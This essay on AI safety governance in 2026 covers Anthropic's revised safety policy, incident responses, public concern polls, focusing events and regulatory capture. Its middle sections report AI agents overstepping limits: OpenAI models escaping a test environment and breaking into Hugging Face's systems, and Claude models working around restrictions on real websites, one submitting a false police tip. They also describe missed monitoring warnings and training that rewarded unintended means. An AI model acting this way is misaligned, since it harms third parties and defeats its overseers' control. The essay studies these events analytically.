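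In the new version, Anthropic no longer implies that it would pause. It now recommends that the industry strongly protect models from theft by hostile states, instead of promising to do so itself. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards.

Under its old policy, Anthropic had to make an "affirmative case" that it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level if a model could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher. Anthropic had decided that its Claude Opus 4.6 model didn't reach that level, but it admitted on 10 February that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective. Two weeks later, Anthropic rewrote the policy and replaced this threshold with a much higher one, at which AI would compress two years of progress into one.

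In exchange, Anthropic promised a risk report every three to six months. In these reports, it assesses the overall danger from its models, including some it uses only internally, and explains why it decided to proceed. It also introduced a roadmap of safety goals, which it grades publicly but doesn't treat as binding.

Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for the change. It had hoped that reaching a threshold would be a clear signal to governments and other companies, but the thresholds turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests weren't good enough to show that it was high. A longer laboratory trial also gave ambiguous results, and such trials take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. Gradual progress may therefore not leave institutions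 enough time to learn, because models can improve in small steps faster than researchers can study each step.

The US government had also shifted its priorities toward competitiveness and growth, and Anthropic thought one company might be unable to achieve some of the stronger safeguards alone. It cited a finding by RAND, a research organization, that nobody could yet protect a model from the most capable states. It argued that if it stopped while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace. But Anthropic also wrote in the policy that this situation "has not yet arisen". It loosened its commitment because it expected a competitive problem, not because a particular rival had just overtaken it, so a test based only on past events would miss the reason for the change.

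Williams and Freund disliked the rewrite at first and came to see it more favourably, but they still think Anthropic is now more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks. Under the old rule, releasing such a model would have damaged the company's reputation and perhaps led regulators to step in. A pause would have been a costly, credible signal of danger, and a report that calls the risk too high while defending the release won't have the same effect. Other companies may use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without adding new ones. Anthropic also still sets its own goals and judges its own progress, and its risk reports get outside review only in narrow circumstances.

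However, the old commitment was weaker than many people thought, because it had an exception for competitors. Williams and Freund had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause. They thought it could have kept the promise and fallen behind, kept it and used the exception, or dropped it and explained why. They prefer the last option, which they see as the honest one. The old rule also gave the company a reason to avoid declaring that it had reached a threshold, because that could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause.

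Their three options leave out one they raise elsewhere in the article. Anthropic could have given up the general promise to pause and still bound itself to something less demanding, such as a minimum budget for safety work or board approval before every release above a certain level. The collective action problem is a good reason not to pause alone, but it doesn't explain why so many of the replacement goals are voluntary.

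Anthropic has carried out several of the new promises. It published its *Risk Report* (2026) in August, within the promised interval. By October it had built an automated system for finding ways around its biological weapons safeguards, nearly three months before its target date, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026).

The argument about incentives also has some support. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that on 10 November Anthropic declared that it had met its new threshold for AI research. Anthropic based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, although it didn't think its newest model met the threshold by itself. It could easily have waited if it had wanted to delay the declaration. But it made the declaration in a share prospectus, and investors can sue over risks that a prospectus omits, so securities law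 may explain its candour just as well as the new policy does. Declaring that it had met the threshold also no longer threatened to stop the company's work.

### The warnings before OpenAI's security incident

In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from an isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The breach was serious but had limited immediate consequences (Booth, 2026, *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*).

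OpenAI had at least two warnings before the Hugging Face breach. In late May, an internal team saw AI agents breaking the limits of their test environment, but OpenAI's teams didn't raise the alarm, according to The Stack's *OpenAI released the full Hugging Face report*. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity on 27 June, and that on-call staff traced it to the agents but decided the evaluation didn't need to stop.

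The main part of the intrusion began 11 days later, on 8 July, and peaked between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI did not find evidence that its own models were responsible until 20 July, and it said so publicly the following day. These dates come from OpenAI's investigation, as reported in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026).

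The decision of 27 June resembles NASA's approach to the O-rings. In both cases, staff saw a sign of danger, investigated it and let the work continue. OpenAI's investigators also found that training had sometimes rewarded models for succeeding by unintended means. The company said it was constantly fighting such behaviour and had fixed the vast majority of the cases it had seen. Engineers who regularly meet a problem and usually fix it can easily stop treating the next case as a warning.

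OpenAI conceded that "with the benefit of hindsight" some early signals could have led to a faster response. Hindsight may make the decision to let the evaluation continue look worse than it was. If on-call staff had examined 200 alerts that summer and 199 were harmless, continuing would have seemed reasonable each time. Outsiders can't judge how careless the decision was without knowing how many alerts were harmless. The May warning is harder to excuse, because it gave the company about six weeks to find out what the agents were doing.

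Independent reviewers could have helped to settle this, but OpenAI asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. That period includes most of the attack but neither of the earlier warnings, so the public knows about the decisions in May and June mainly from OpenAI, the company that made them. OpenAI gave the reviewers, METR and another research group called Redwood Research, about 1,300 records of what the agents had done and reasoned. Their 91-page report came out on the same day as OpenAI's own. METR called this an excellent precedent for independent investigation.

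OpenAI's response after 21 July was much stronger. It paused some work on its models, delayed the release of Astra and improved its monitoring of agents during research. By November it was monitoring its models in most internal and external uses, including every internal use in which they could operate tools, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). The company had also accepted that an isolated computing environment isn't enough alone to contain a highly capable model. Constantin estimates that the new monitoring uses about 20% of computing power. That is a large share for a company short of computing power, which makes the reform more credible but will also make the monitoring an obvious target for cuts when money or computing power is tight.

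OpenAI also came to see the incident as an example of a broader problem, after first treating it mainly as a security failure. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* attributes the breach to models that turned to misaligned strategies when tasks were hard, and treats cyberattacks as one of several possible results. A company that learned only the security lesson would have built a stronger barrier and perhaps missed the next failure, just as governments prepared for another SARS and then faced a virus that spread differently.

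This fits the research on airlines, which improved after near misses whose danger was obvious but not after other near misses. OpenAI let the ambiguous warnings pass and changed a great deal after a public breach at another company. It was also under outside pressure by then, since Alabama's attorney general had subpoenaed it and other states had asked it to preserve documents. Four months of stricter practice is a good start, but it is too early to know whether it will last, since NASA's reforms after *Challenger* also looked strong in their first year.

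### Anthropic's disclosure and the autumn resignations

Other developers looked for similar problems after OpenAI published its own. Axios reports that in the weeks after the incident, Anthropic and Meta both said their models had also got into real systems during tests. Publishing failures makes it easier for AI companies to learn from each other's accidents, as airlines do.

On 9 October, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases, the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic judged the impact minimal but suspended live internet access in all its internal evaluations.

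That is a strong response to minor harm, and so a better example of learning from a near miss than OpenAI's conduct in June. Anthropic did much worse at detecting the harm. In July, one model had submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. The police treated the tip as spam, so it did little damage, but Anthropic took two months to detect and report it, a delay the police called "unacceptable". A suspension is also easy to reverse. Models that work online eventually have to be tested there, so the conditions Anthropic sets for restoring internet access during tests will be more important evidence than the suspension.

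Barkett and colleagues suggest comparing the revisions with the accounts of people who leave the companies. Several who left between 2024 and 2026 said standards had slipped over a series of releases in which nothing visibly went wrong. In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. By early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when necessary.

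Robinson's complaint carries particular weight because someone who writes a company's safety reports knows what goes into them. But people who resign are not a random sample of the staff, and those who think standards are improving have no reason to resign publicly. Among those who stayed, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the risk of extinction within a decade above 10% while judging current models to be low-risk. His case suggests that some people at these companies still see the danger clearly but disagree with those who left about whether to keep working there.

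In October the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio urged staff who put safety first to leave the frontier companies. Departures can inform the public and make it harder for a company to recruit, but they also remove the employees most likely to object when someone must quickly decide whether to continue a test. Barkett and colleagues recommend that companies answer safety objections in writing and let staff raise them outside the chain of command that is under pressure to release products. Procedures like these would make it more useful for safety-minded employees to stay.

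### The training delay

On 30 November, nine months after Anthropic gave up its commitment to pause, Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company would delay the main training run for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The purpose was to improve the model's alignment and protect it better from theft. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company was also moving more than 100 technical employees from capabilities work to alignment and related projects. Anthropic also paused general release of new frontier models, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026).

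Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic wanted to hold itself to a higher standard. If so, the company acted before a failure forced it to, which is rare in the history of accidents. The decision also counts somewhat against the normalization account, because a company under competitive pressure gave up some speed. But OpenAI had already paused some of its work and delayed Astra after the July incident. Anthropic's delay also came after a public disclosure, a prominent resignation and what *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) calls "mounting criticism" from people who work on AI safety. Anthropic's shares rose on the news, so investors at least didn't punish it for slowing down.

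The effect on safety may be small. Lifland and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, though they thought their model slightly underestimated the effect. On those figures, postponing them by one day takes two to three weeks of delay, because Anthropic's other research continues while the training run is on hold.

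Amodei, by contrast, calls a six-week delay very substantial in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Both views can be right, since a delay may erase a good part of one company's lead and still do little to slow the field.

Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it for research to make future models more capable. Lifland's group expects this to have a larger effect if Anthropic keeps it up throughout the takeoff, delaying the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the AI Futures Project's model and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. Researchers would lose little during the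 wait because they could keep using the previous model, which would be only slightly worse. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the offer hopelessly inadequate and compares Anthropic to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 to 85 km/h when he should stop the car.

Lifland also thinks that trying a short wait should make a longer one easier to introduce, because the company will have found out which teams need exceptions and how to enforce the rule. That would count as institutional learning if the company keeps the wait in place after the experiment ends.

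Outsiders can't easily check whether Anthropic gave up anything by delaying training. When StanislavKrym (2026) shared the announcement on the forum LessWrong in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, one reader asked whether the company might have finished a round of pretraining and planned to spend those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders with roughly the access of an employee, who could compare the original training schedule with what the company's computers did in December.

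## Whether slow change raises enough alarm to bring reform

AI companies made most of their changes in 2026 voluntarily, and a company can undo a voluntary change when money runs short or a rival pulls ahead. Laws are harder to undo, but legislators seldom impose costly rules on an industry unless many people are worried. The case for gradual progress therefore depends partly on whether slow change worries people enough for legislators to act.

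In his 1995 essay *Anecdotes and the shifting baseline syndrome of fisheries*, the fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly gave a reason to doubt that slow change raises enough alarm to bring reform. He argued that each generation of fisheries scientists treated the fish stocks at the start of their careers as normal and measured losses from there. The stocks had shrunk again by the time the next generation began work, so each generation saw only a modest part of the total decline. Pauly mentioned a colleague's grandfather, who was annoyed in the 1920s that bluefin tuna kept getting tangled in his mackerel nets off Denmark. Scientists had no place for such stories in their data, so they had forgotten how many fish there used to be.

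### A simple model of alarm

A small model helps to show when this kind of forgetting matters. It is only an illustration. Suppose that people's alarm about a danger is the gap *d* between its level today and the level they had come to think of as normal by last year. Each year their idea of normal closes a share *k* of the gap. If the danger grows by *g* a year, then

next year's *d* = (1 − *k*) × this year's *d* + *g*

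The gap stops widening once people adjust each year by as much as the danger grows (*k* × *d* = *g*), so alarm settles at *g*/*k*. With *g* = 1 and *k* = 0.2, alarm never exceeds 5, however long the danger keeps growing. The table compares this with a single jump of 20 in the first year.

| Year | Alarm, steady rise of 1 a year | Alarm, one jump of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 20.0 |
| 2 | 1.8 | 16.0 |
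| 3 | 2.4 | 12.8 |
| 4 | 3.0 | 10.2 |
| 5 | 3.4 | 8.2 |
| 10 | 4.5 | 2.7 |
| 20 | 4.9 | 0.3 |

After 20 years the danger has grown by 20 either way. A legislature that acts only when alarm passes 10 has four years in which to act if the danger jumps, but none if it rises steadily.

But gradual change produces the same total alarm, spread over more years. If the steady rise stops after year 20 and people go on adjusting, the yearly figures in each column eventually add up to 100. This spread is a disadvantage if reform needs a peak in alarm, but it could be an advantage if campaigners need a long period of moderate support to raise money, collect evidence and draft a bill.

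In the model, slower forgetting can also raise alarm as a shock would. If people closed only 5% of the gap each year, the same steady rise would push alarm towards 20. An agency could try to slow forgetting by comparing every new AI model with a fixed reference, such as the best model of 2021, as well as with last year's.

If a danger instead grows by a constant share *r* each year, alarm settles at *r*/(*r* + *k*) of the danger's current level. With *k* still at 0.2, alarm stays at about 13% of that level if the danger grows 3% a year, and at 83% if it doubles every year. If it doubled every seven months, as METR found that AI models' time horizons did, alarm would stay above 90%, because people's idea of normal would always be badly out of date.

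This is the best reason to think AI differs from fish stocks, but it assumes people respond to the absolute size of a change. If each doubling instead feels like a step of the same size, exponential growth feels like a steady rise, and alarm again levels off.

### Unusual weather and frozen lakes

Weather is useful for measuring how fast people's idea of normal changes, because everyone experiences it and many people comment on it publicly. In *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception*, Moore, Obradovich and colleagues (2019) collected 2.18 billion Twitter posts sent from the continental United States between March 2014 and November 2016. For each county and week, they counted the posts about weather and compared the temperature with the 1981–1990 average for that place and time of year.

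People commented more on temperatures that were unusual for the place and season. But in counties that had the same unusual cold for more than five years in a row, people no longer found it worth mentioning. Their idea of normal seemed to be based on the weather two to eight years earlier, especially two to four years earlier. The model's value of 0.2 corresponds to a baseline that is five years old on average, so 0.2 is reasonable for weather, if perhaps slightly low.

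People might have stopped commenting because they had adapted, for instance by buying warmer clothes. To check this, Moore and colleagues measured the mood of posts that didn't mention the weather. Extreme temperatures still made these posts more negative after five to ten years of exposure, so people had stopped talking about something that still bothered them. If the same happens with AI, a fall in public complaints about misbehaving models would be poor evidence that the models were doing less harm.

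The researchers then applied this moving baseline to projections for a century of high greenhouse gas emissions. The country became much warmer than it was in 1981–2010, but the average year was only slightly warm compared with what people would by then consider normal. About 26% of years would seem cooler than expected.

Twitter posts show what people found worth mentioning, which isn't the same as what they believe or how they vote. But in a preliminary comparison of counties, Moore and colleagues found that belief in climate change was related to how unusual recent weather had been against the moving baseline, even after they accounted for total warming. They warned that their results cover only ordinary temperatures. Storms, floods and wildfires may be harder to get used to.

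The way a gradual change is presented also affects how large it seems. Liu, Snell and colleagues (2025) tested this with graphs in *Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change*. The idea came from Lake Carnegie in Princeton, New Jersey. *Informing the Boiling Frog* recounts that residents there had seen no dramatic floods or droughts, but they missed skating on the lake, which had stopped freezing.

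Participants in one study learned about a fictional town with cold winters and a tradition of skating. Some saw a graph of the town's average winter temperature from 1939 to 2019, and others saw whether its lake had frozen in each of those winters. The two sets of data had equally strong trends. Those who saw the temperatures rated the impact of climate change on the town at 6.6 out of 10, while those who saw the lake data rated it at 7.5, according to SciCommBites' *Graphs that make the frog jump*. Data from real lakes produced a similar difference, 6.7 compared with 7.8.

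A further experiment suggested why: 73% of the people who saw the lake graph thought they could see a point where the pattern changed, compared with 56% of those who saw the temperatures. Liu and colleagues call this an "illusion" of sudden shifts because the underlying trend was gradual in both cases. The effect is moderate, and they measured ratings on a screen, not willingness to pay a tax or write to a representative.

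Much of what happens in AI can be reported as a gradual trend or as a yes-or-no event. A rise in the length of task a model can complete is a gradual trend, like the temperature graph. A model breaking into another company's computers is an event that either happened or didn't, like the lake freezing. The thresholds in safety frameworks were supposed to provide yes-or-no signals too, but Anthropic's proved too ambiguous. Unplanned events may therefore mark the stages of AI progress better than the thresholds companies designed for that purpose.

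### Concern about AI since 2021

If people get used to AI as they get used to warm winters, their concern should fade between shocks. The longest series of survey data on this comes from Pew Research Center, a US polling organization, which asks whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or both equally. The table shows the percentage who were more concerned than excited, from Pew's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026).

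| Year | All adults | 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37 | 31 | 34 | 41 | 43 |
| 2022 | 38 | 29 | 34 | 43 | 45 |
| 2023 | 52 | 42 | 48 | 59 | 61 |
| 2024 | 51 | 39 | 47 | 56 | 59 |
| 2025 | 50 | 47 | 48 | 52 | 56 |
| 2026 | 52 | 55 | 51 | 47 | 59 |

The 2021 question was worded slightly differently. It used the phrase "artificial intelligence computer programs" and began with a short definition (Pew Research Center, *American Trends Panel Wave 195*, 2026). The wording has stayed the same since December 2022, so the change in wording did not cause the large jump in 2023.

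That 14-point jump took eight months. OpenAI had released ChatGPT two weeks before the December 2022 survey, and by August 2023 a large part of the public had heard of it or tried it. For the next three years concern hardly moved, although the models improved enormously. The model predicts roughly this plateau when people experience a danger as rising steadily.

The total stayed flat, but between 2023 and 2026 concern rose by 13 points among adults under 30 and fell by 12 points among those aged 50 to 64. The question also doesn't measure whether people who were already more concerned than excited have since become more worried.

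On other questions, concern did fall and then rise again. In surveys that the polling company Gallup runs with Bentley University, 40% of Americans thought in 2023 that AI did more harm than good. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that this share fell to 31% in 2025 and returned to 39% in 2026. Among adults under 30, it rose from 27% in 2024 to 47% in 2026. Gallup ran the latest survey in May, two months before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, so the breach can't explain the rise.

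Worry that AI would cause the end of the human race followed a similar path. In April 2023, YouGov, another polling company, found that 46% of US adults were very or somewhat concerned about this. When YouGov (2023) asked again in November, the figure was 43%, and by late 2024 it was 36%, according to MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?*. This drop is the clearest sign of normalization in the AI surveys, since models became much more capable over those 20 months. By 2026 concern had risen again, mostly among liberals. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals who were concerned rose from 42% in 2023 to 61%, while the share of conservatives barely changed, from 45% to 44%.

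YouGov surveys people who volunteer for its online panel. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) excludes such polls because they can be badly biased. It compares five surveys that recruited people at random, and in all five, more people were negative about AI than positive. Any bias in YouGov's polls matters less for a trend than for a single figure if the company keeps its methods the same.

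People don't seem to mind AI less as they become more familiar with it. In Gallup's surveys, the share who called themselves at least somewhat knowledgeable about AI rose from 64% in 2024 to 70% in 2026, while attitudes toward it soured. In YouGov's late 2024 survey, 49% of people who said they knew a great deal about AI worried that it would end humanity, well above the average. In a poll by the US magazine The Argument, voters opposed a ban on automation in most industries. The exceptions were software engineering and manufacturing, which already had the most exposure to AI.

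Jobs may partly explain the difference between AI and the weather. Quinnipiac University (2026) found that the share of Americans who expected AI to reduce job opportunities rose from 56% in April 2025 to 70% in March 2026. A person who loses a job, or can't find a first one, experiences slow labour market change as a yes-or-no event, much like the skaters at Lake Carnegie. That would fit the sharp rise in concern among young people.

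Support for regulation is already very broad. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found in September that 86% of Americans supported independent safety standards for AI companies and 73% were concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. The question about survival used the phrase "could potentially", which invites more agreement than YouGov's wording. The same month, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

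So a lack of public worry is probably not the main obstacle to reform, but these questions don't measure how many people would change their vote over AI. In a discussion of The Argument's poll, Kobe Yank-Jacobs asked what would make the issue more prominent in voters' minds and feared that the answer was "a crisis". Lakshya Jain, the magazine's director of political data, compared the situation with abortion. Before the Supreme Court ended the constitutional right to abortion in 2022, polls had found that people opposed ending it, but they gave little idea of how much doing so would hurt Republicans.

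### How concern becomes law

Political scientists have studied why legislatures ignore some problems for decades and then act on them within months. In *After Disaster* (1997), Thomas Birkland examined what he called focusing events. These are sudden, fairly rare and harmful, and the public and policymakers learn of them at almost the same time. The timing matters because an industry or agency that learns of a problem first can often shape how people see it.

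Congress had argued since the 1970s about who should pay for oil spills. In March 1989 the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska, and in August 1990 Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act. The spill made inaction embarrassing and weakened the groups that had blocked a law, though it taught legislators little new about tankers.

Birkland also found that similar disasters can have very different effects, depending on whether an organized group is ready to use the attention they bring. A community of scientists and engineers used each earthquake to press for research and stronger buildings. No comparable community existed for hurricanes at the time, and after a hurricane Congress talked mostly about relief for the victims.

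Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones found in *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993) that policy in a field usually changes very little for many years, and then changes a great deal in a short time. In quiet periods, a small circle of officials, experts and companies runs the field, and its favourable public image gives outsiders little reason to interfere. US nuclear power worked this way in the 1950s. Critics later drew attention to the dangers and took their case to the courts, the states and other committees of Congress, and the circle quickly lost control.

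Politicians can attend to only a few subjects at once, and the procedures of government make any change difficult, so a problem can get much worse before anyone responds. In this account, a slowly growing danger may lead to no change in the law for years and then to a large correction, perhaps after an event that would have passed unnoticed earlier. Gradualists can take some comfort from this, because years of moderate concern may not be wasted. But nobody can choose when the correction comes, and with AI it might come after the most dangerous systems are already in use.

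### A medicine and a fuel additive

Two American cases from the 1920s and 1930s show that whether deaths lead to reform depends heavily on what is already in place when they occur. In 1933 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sought to replace a 1906 law that let companies sell medicines without first showing they were safe. Makers of popular remedies fought the bill, and it stalled for almost five years.

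In the autumn of 1937 the S. E. Massengill Company began selling a liquid form of sulfanilamide, an effective new drug against infections. Its chemist had dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, a poison, and nobody at the company had tested whether the mixture was safe. It killed more than 100 people, many of them children. The law did not forbid selling an untested poison as medicine, so the FDA could seize the product only because the company had called it an "elixir", which implied, falsely, that it contained alcohol.

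Congress passed the new law in June 1938. The deaths had helped the law pass and had also changed its contents, so that it now required manufacturers to show that a new drug was safe before they sold it. In 1960 and 1961, the FDA reviewer Frances Kelsey used the agency's authority under this law to keep thalidomide off the American market by repeatedly asking for more evidence. In other countries, the drug caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies.

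The history of leaded petrol began with an equally alarming event. In October 1924 five workers died at a Standard Oil refinery in New Jersey after exposure to tetraethyl lead, an additive that made engines run more smoothly. Some hallucinated and became violent before they died, dozens of others fell ill, and newspapers wrote about "loony gas". Several cities and states banned the fuel. In 1925 the manufacturer suspended sales. The Surgeon General, the federal government's chief public health official, called a conference that year and appointed a committee.

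The committee examined 252 men, mostly drivers and garage workers, over several months. In January 1926 it reported no good grounds for a ban, but asked the government to continue the research because lead might take much longer to do visible harm. The government didn't fund that work. Sales resumed, and for about four decades most research on the health effects came from scientists the industry paid. Federal regulators ordered the first reductions in 1973, and leaded petrol for ordinary cars stayed legal until the end of 1995.

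The refinery deaths met all of Birkland's conditions for a focusing event, and manufacturers handled the concentrated additive more carefully from then on. But the men had died from a large dose at work, while the public faced a small dose every day for years. By making the work safer, the industry removed the main source of alarm about the public's exposure. Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, predicted in 1925 that the poisoning would develop so slowly that nearly everyone would be using the fuel before the public and the government noticed.

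The drug reformers also had a bill already before Congress and an agency ready to enforce it. In 1924 there was no such bill, and no federal agency had clear power over what went into petrol. The cause of the 1937 deaths was beyond dispute, whereas the effects of low doses of lead were uncertain and the industry soon controlled most of the research. Franklin Roosevelt's administration was also much more willing to regulate business than Calvin Coolidge's had been. With only two cases, nobody can say which of these differences mattered most.

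The use of lead in gasoline ended without a second disaster. From 1975, American carmakers met new pollution limits by fitting most new cars with catalytic converters, which lead ruins. By then, scientists also had better evidence that lead was harmful. Reform can happen without a shock, as Parson found for car pollution in general, but here it took half a century.

### Whether an AI warning shot would help

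Many people who worry about AI have hoped that a serious but survivable accident would persuade governments to act. Nate Soares, who then led the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that studies the dangers of advanced AI, rejected this hope in *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much* (2022). He pointed out that COVID-19 had killed millions of people, yet governments still hadn't stopped research that makes viruses more dangerous. He thought that research would be easier to ban than AI, because only a few scientists had much interest in it, whereas huge companies stand to gain from AI. Soares therefore saw little reason to expect governments to ban AI after an accident.

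Readers who replied to Soares questioned how hard anyone had tried. They asked whether campaigners could stop a particular grant by meeting the head of the National Institutes of Health, which funds much of this research, or by becoming grant reviewers there. One reader wrote that nobody seemed to be working on it very seriously. Another named the Pandemic Prevention Network, but according to its website in October 2022, that group's operations were on hold.

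This is a good objection. COVID-19 may resemble the hurricanes in Birkland's research, where few people had a specific demand ready when the disaster came. Soares could answer that the lack of a campaign, even after a pandemic, is itself a bad sign about how societies respond. But people can correct that kind of failure before the next disaster, as the drug reformers of the 1930s had done.

*The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* emphasizes preparation even more. Its author immediately recognized ChatGPT as a warning, but had already spent years thinking about what such a system would mean for safety and regulation, and concludes that "most of the action happened beforehand". The essay adds that several warnings have already failed because even experts couldn't agree on what was happening.

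A frightening AI incident may also backfire if some governments and investors conclude mainly that AI is powerful and that they need more of it. People also differ in what alarms them. A model that deceives its testers may worry a safety researcher but not a senator. Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac, said of the September 2026 poll that Americans were much more worried about people using AI to harm others than about AI itself threatening humans, so an AI-assisted attack by criminals might move the public more than a model's escape from a test environment.

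The Hugging Face breach of July 2026 was the closest event so far to the one Soares had in mind, and it led OpenAI to tighten its practices considerably. This suggests that warnings can have some effect, but it is weak evidence against Soares because he was writing about governments. A company's repairs after an accident are more like the new precautions at the lead refineries than the drug law of 1938. The breach was also a poor focusing event, because the public heard about the attack days before OpenAI traced it to its own models.

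Public concern in the autumn of 2026 was high but increasingly partisan. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that 53% of Democrats called the risks of AI very serious in September, compared with 29% of Republicans. This partly supports Wei Dai's prediction that AI risk would become politicized. But the size of the gap depends on the question. Roser notes that in Pew's June survey, 56% of Democrats and 49% of Republicans were more concerned than excited about AI.

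Reformers are better prepared than they were in 2022. Several states have disclosure laws, and Amodei has proposed a detailed federal testing regime. If an AI system caused a disaster as clear-cut as the sulfanilamide deaths of 1937, Congress would have drafts and state laws to build on, just as it already had a bill then. An accident that harmed one company and had an obvious fix would be easier to forget, especially if the larger danger was still years away.

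## Whether time favours the regulator or the regulated industry

Agencies have to enforce a law for years after it passes, often with little public attention. The drug law of 1938 helped keep thalidomide off the American market more than 20 years later. But despite decades of aviation law, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approved the Boeing 737 MAX in 2017, and 346 people died in the two crashes that followed. If agencies tend to get better at their work with age, gradual AI progress gives them time to improve before the most dangerous systems arrive, but if they tend to get weaker, the extra years help the companies.

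### A few firms against millions of people

Suppose a rule is worth $1 billion to five firms and costs 250 million people $1.2 billion, a net loss to the country of $200 million. Each firm gains $200 million, while each person loses only $4.80. A firm can pay lobbyists for years and still profit, but for most people an hour spent reading about the rule is worth more than $4.80. If one person in a hundred gave $4.80 to a campaign against the rule, the campaign would have just $12 million.

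The economist Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) why large groups struggle to organize. Everyone in the group benefits from a successful campaign whether or not they helped, so each person has a reason to leave the work to others. Five firms can organize much more easily, because each gets a large share of the gain and can see which of the others aren't contributing.

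As ProMarket (2021) recounts, another economist, George Stigler, used Olson's point to explain regulation. In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), he argued that an industry usually acquires its own regulation, which "is designed and operated primarily for its benefit". He thought industries wanted protection from new competitors more than subsidies, because they would have to share a subsidy with newcomers. The Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled US air routes and fares, had not allowed a single new long-distance airline since its creation in 1938.

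Stigler also examined US state limits on truck weight in the early 1930s. Trucks took business from railways mainly over short distances, so they were less of a threat in states where the average railway haul was longer. Those states tended to allow heavier trucks. In Texas and Louisiana, a truck that served only one railway station could carry 14,000 pounds. The limit was 7,000 pounds for a truck that served two or more stations and could therefore compete with the train, a difference that concern about road damage doesn't explain.

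Stigler's evidence on occupational licensing was weaker. When he tried to predict how early each state would license occupations such as barbers and vets, more than half of his estimates were not statistically significant. His article showed that industries can win rules that serve them, but not that they usually do. A later essay in ProMarket lists overclaiming first among the article's five core weaknesses.

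Olson's problem applies to AI too, even though someone who fears human extinction has far more at stake than the $4.80 in the example. One person's letter to a senator hardly changes the outcome, and everybody would benefit from a safer policy whether they wrote or not. High stakes help mainly by persuading a few people to pay for a campaign or work on one full time.

### How an agency might weaken with age

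Stigler's argument doesn't depend on time. If industries control their regulation from the start, it matters little to this argument whether AI progress is slow or fast. The political scientist Marver Bernstein did make time a cause of capture. In *Regulating Business by Independent Commission* (1955), he described four stages in the life of an agency:

1. **Gestation.** Reformers campaign for years and win a law, often a compromise.
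2. **Youth.** The new agency is eager but inexperienced, and the industry fights it in court.
3. **Maturity.** The reformers have moved on to other causes and legislators have lost interest. The agency needs the industry's cooperation to get through its daily work, and it begins to manage the industry more than police it.
4. **Old age.** The agency protects its routines and the firms it knows, until a scandal or crisis starts the process again.

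Bernstein's account is plausible, but he gave no fixed timetable for its stages, so it is easy to fit an agency's history to them in hindsight. The account is more useful as a list of things that can go wrong than as a forecast.

Industries can capture regulators without bribery. An agency may depend on the industry for knowledge, as the US government did for decades over leaded petrol. If it lets companies do its technical work, its own engineers get less practice, which gives it more reason to let the companies do more.

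Officials may also hope for jobs in the industry. Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann reported in 2018 that US patent examiners granted more patents to firms that later hired them. But Ed deHaan and colleagues found in 2015 that government lawyers who left the US financial regulator for private law firms had generally been tougher than their peers. A lawyer can impress a future employer by winning difficult cases, while a patent examiner can please one by granting its patents. Researchers therefore learn little from counting job moves unless they also examine what the officials did before leaving.

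A third channel is a shared outlook. The law professor James Kwak called this cultural capture in his account of how finance was regulated before the 2008 crisis. Regulators are more easily persuaded by people they admire, identify with or see often, and they may sincerely come to believe that what is good for the industry is good for the country. Cultural capture is hard to distinguish from learning, because a regulator who spends years with engineers should change some opinions.

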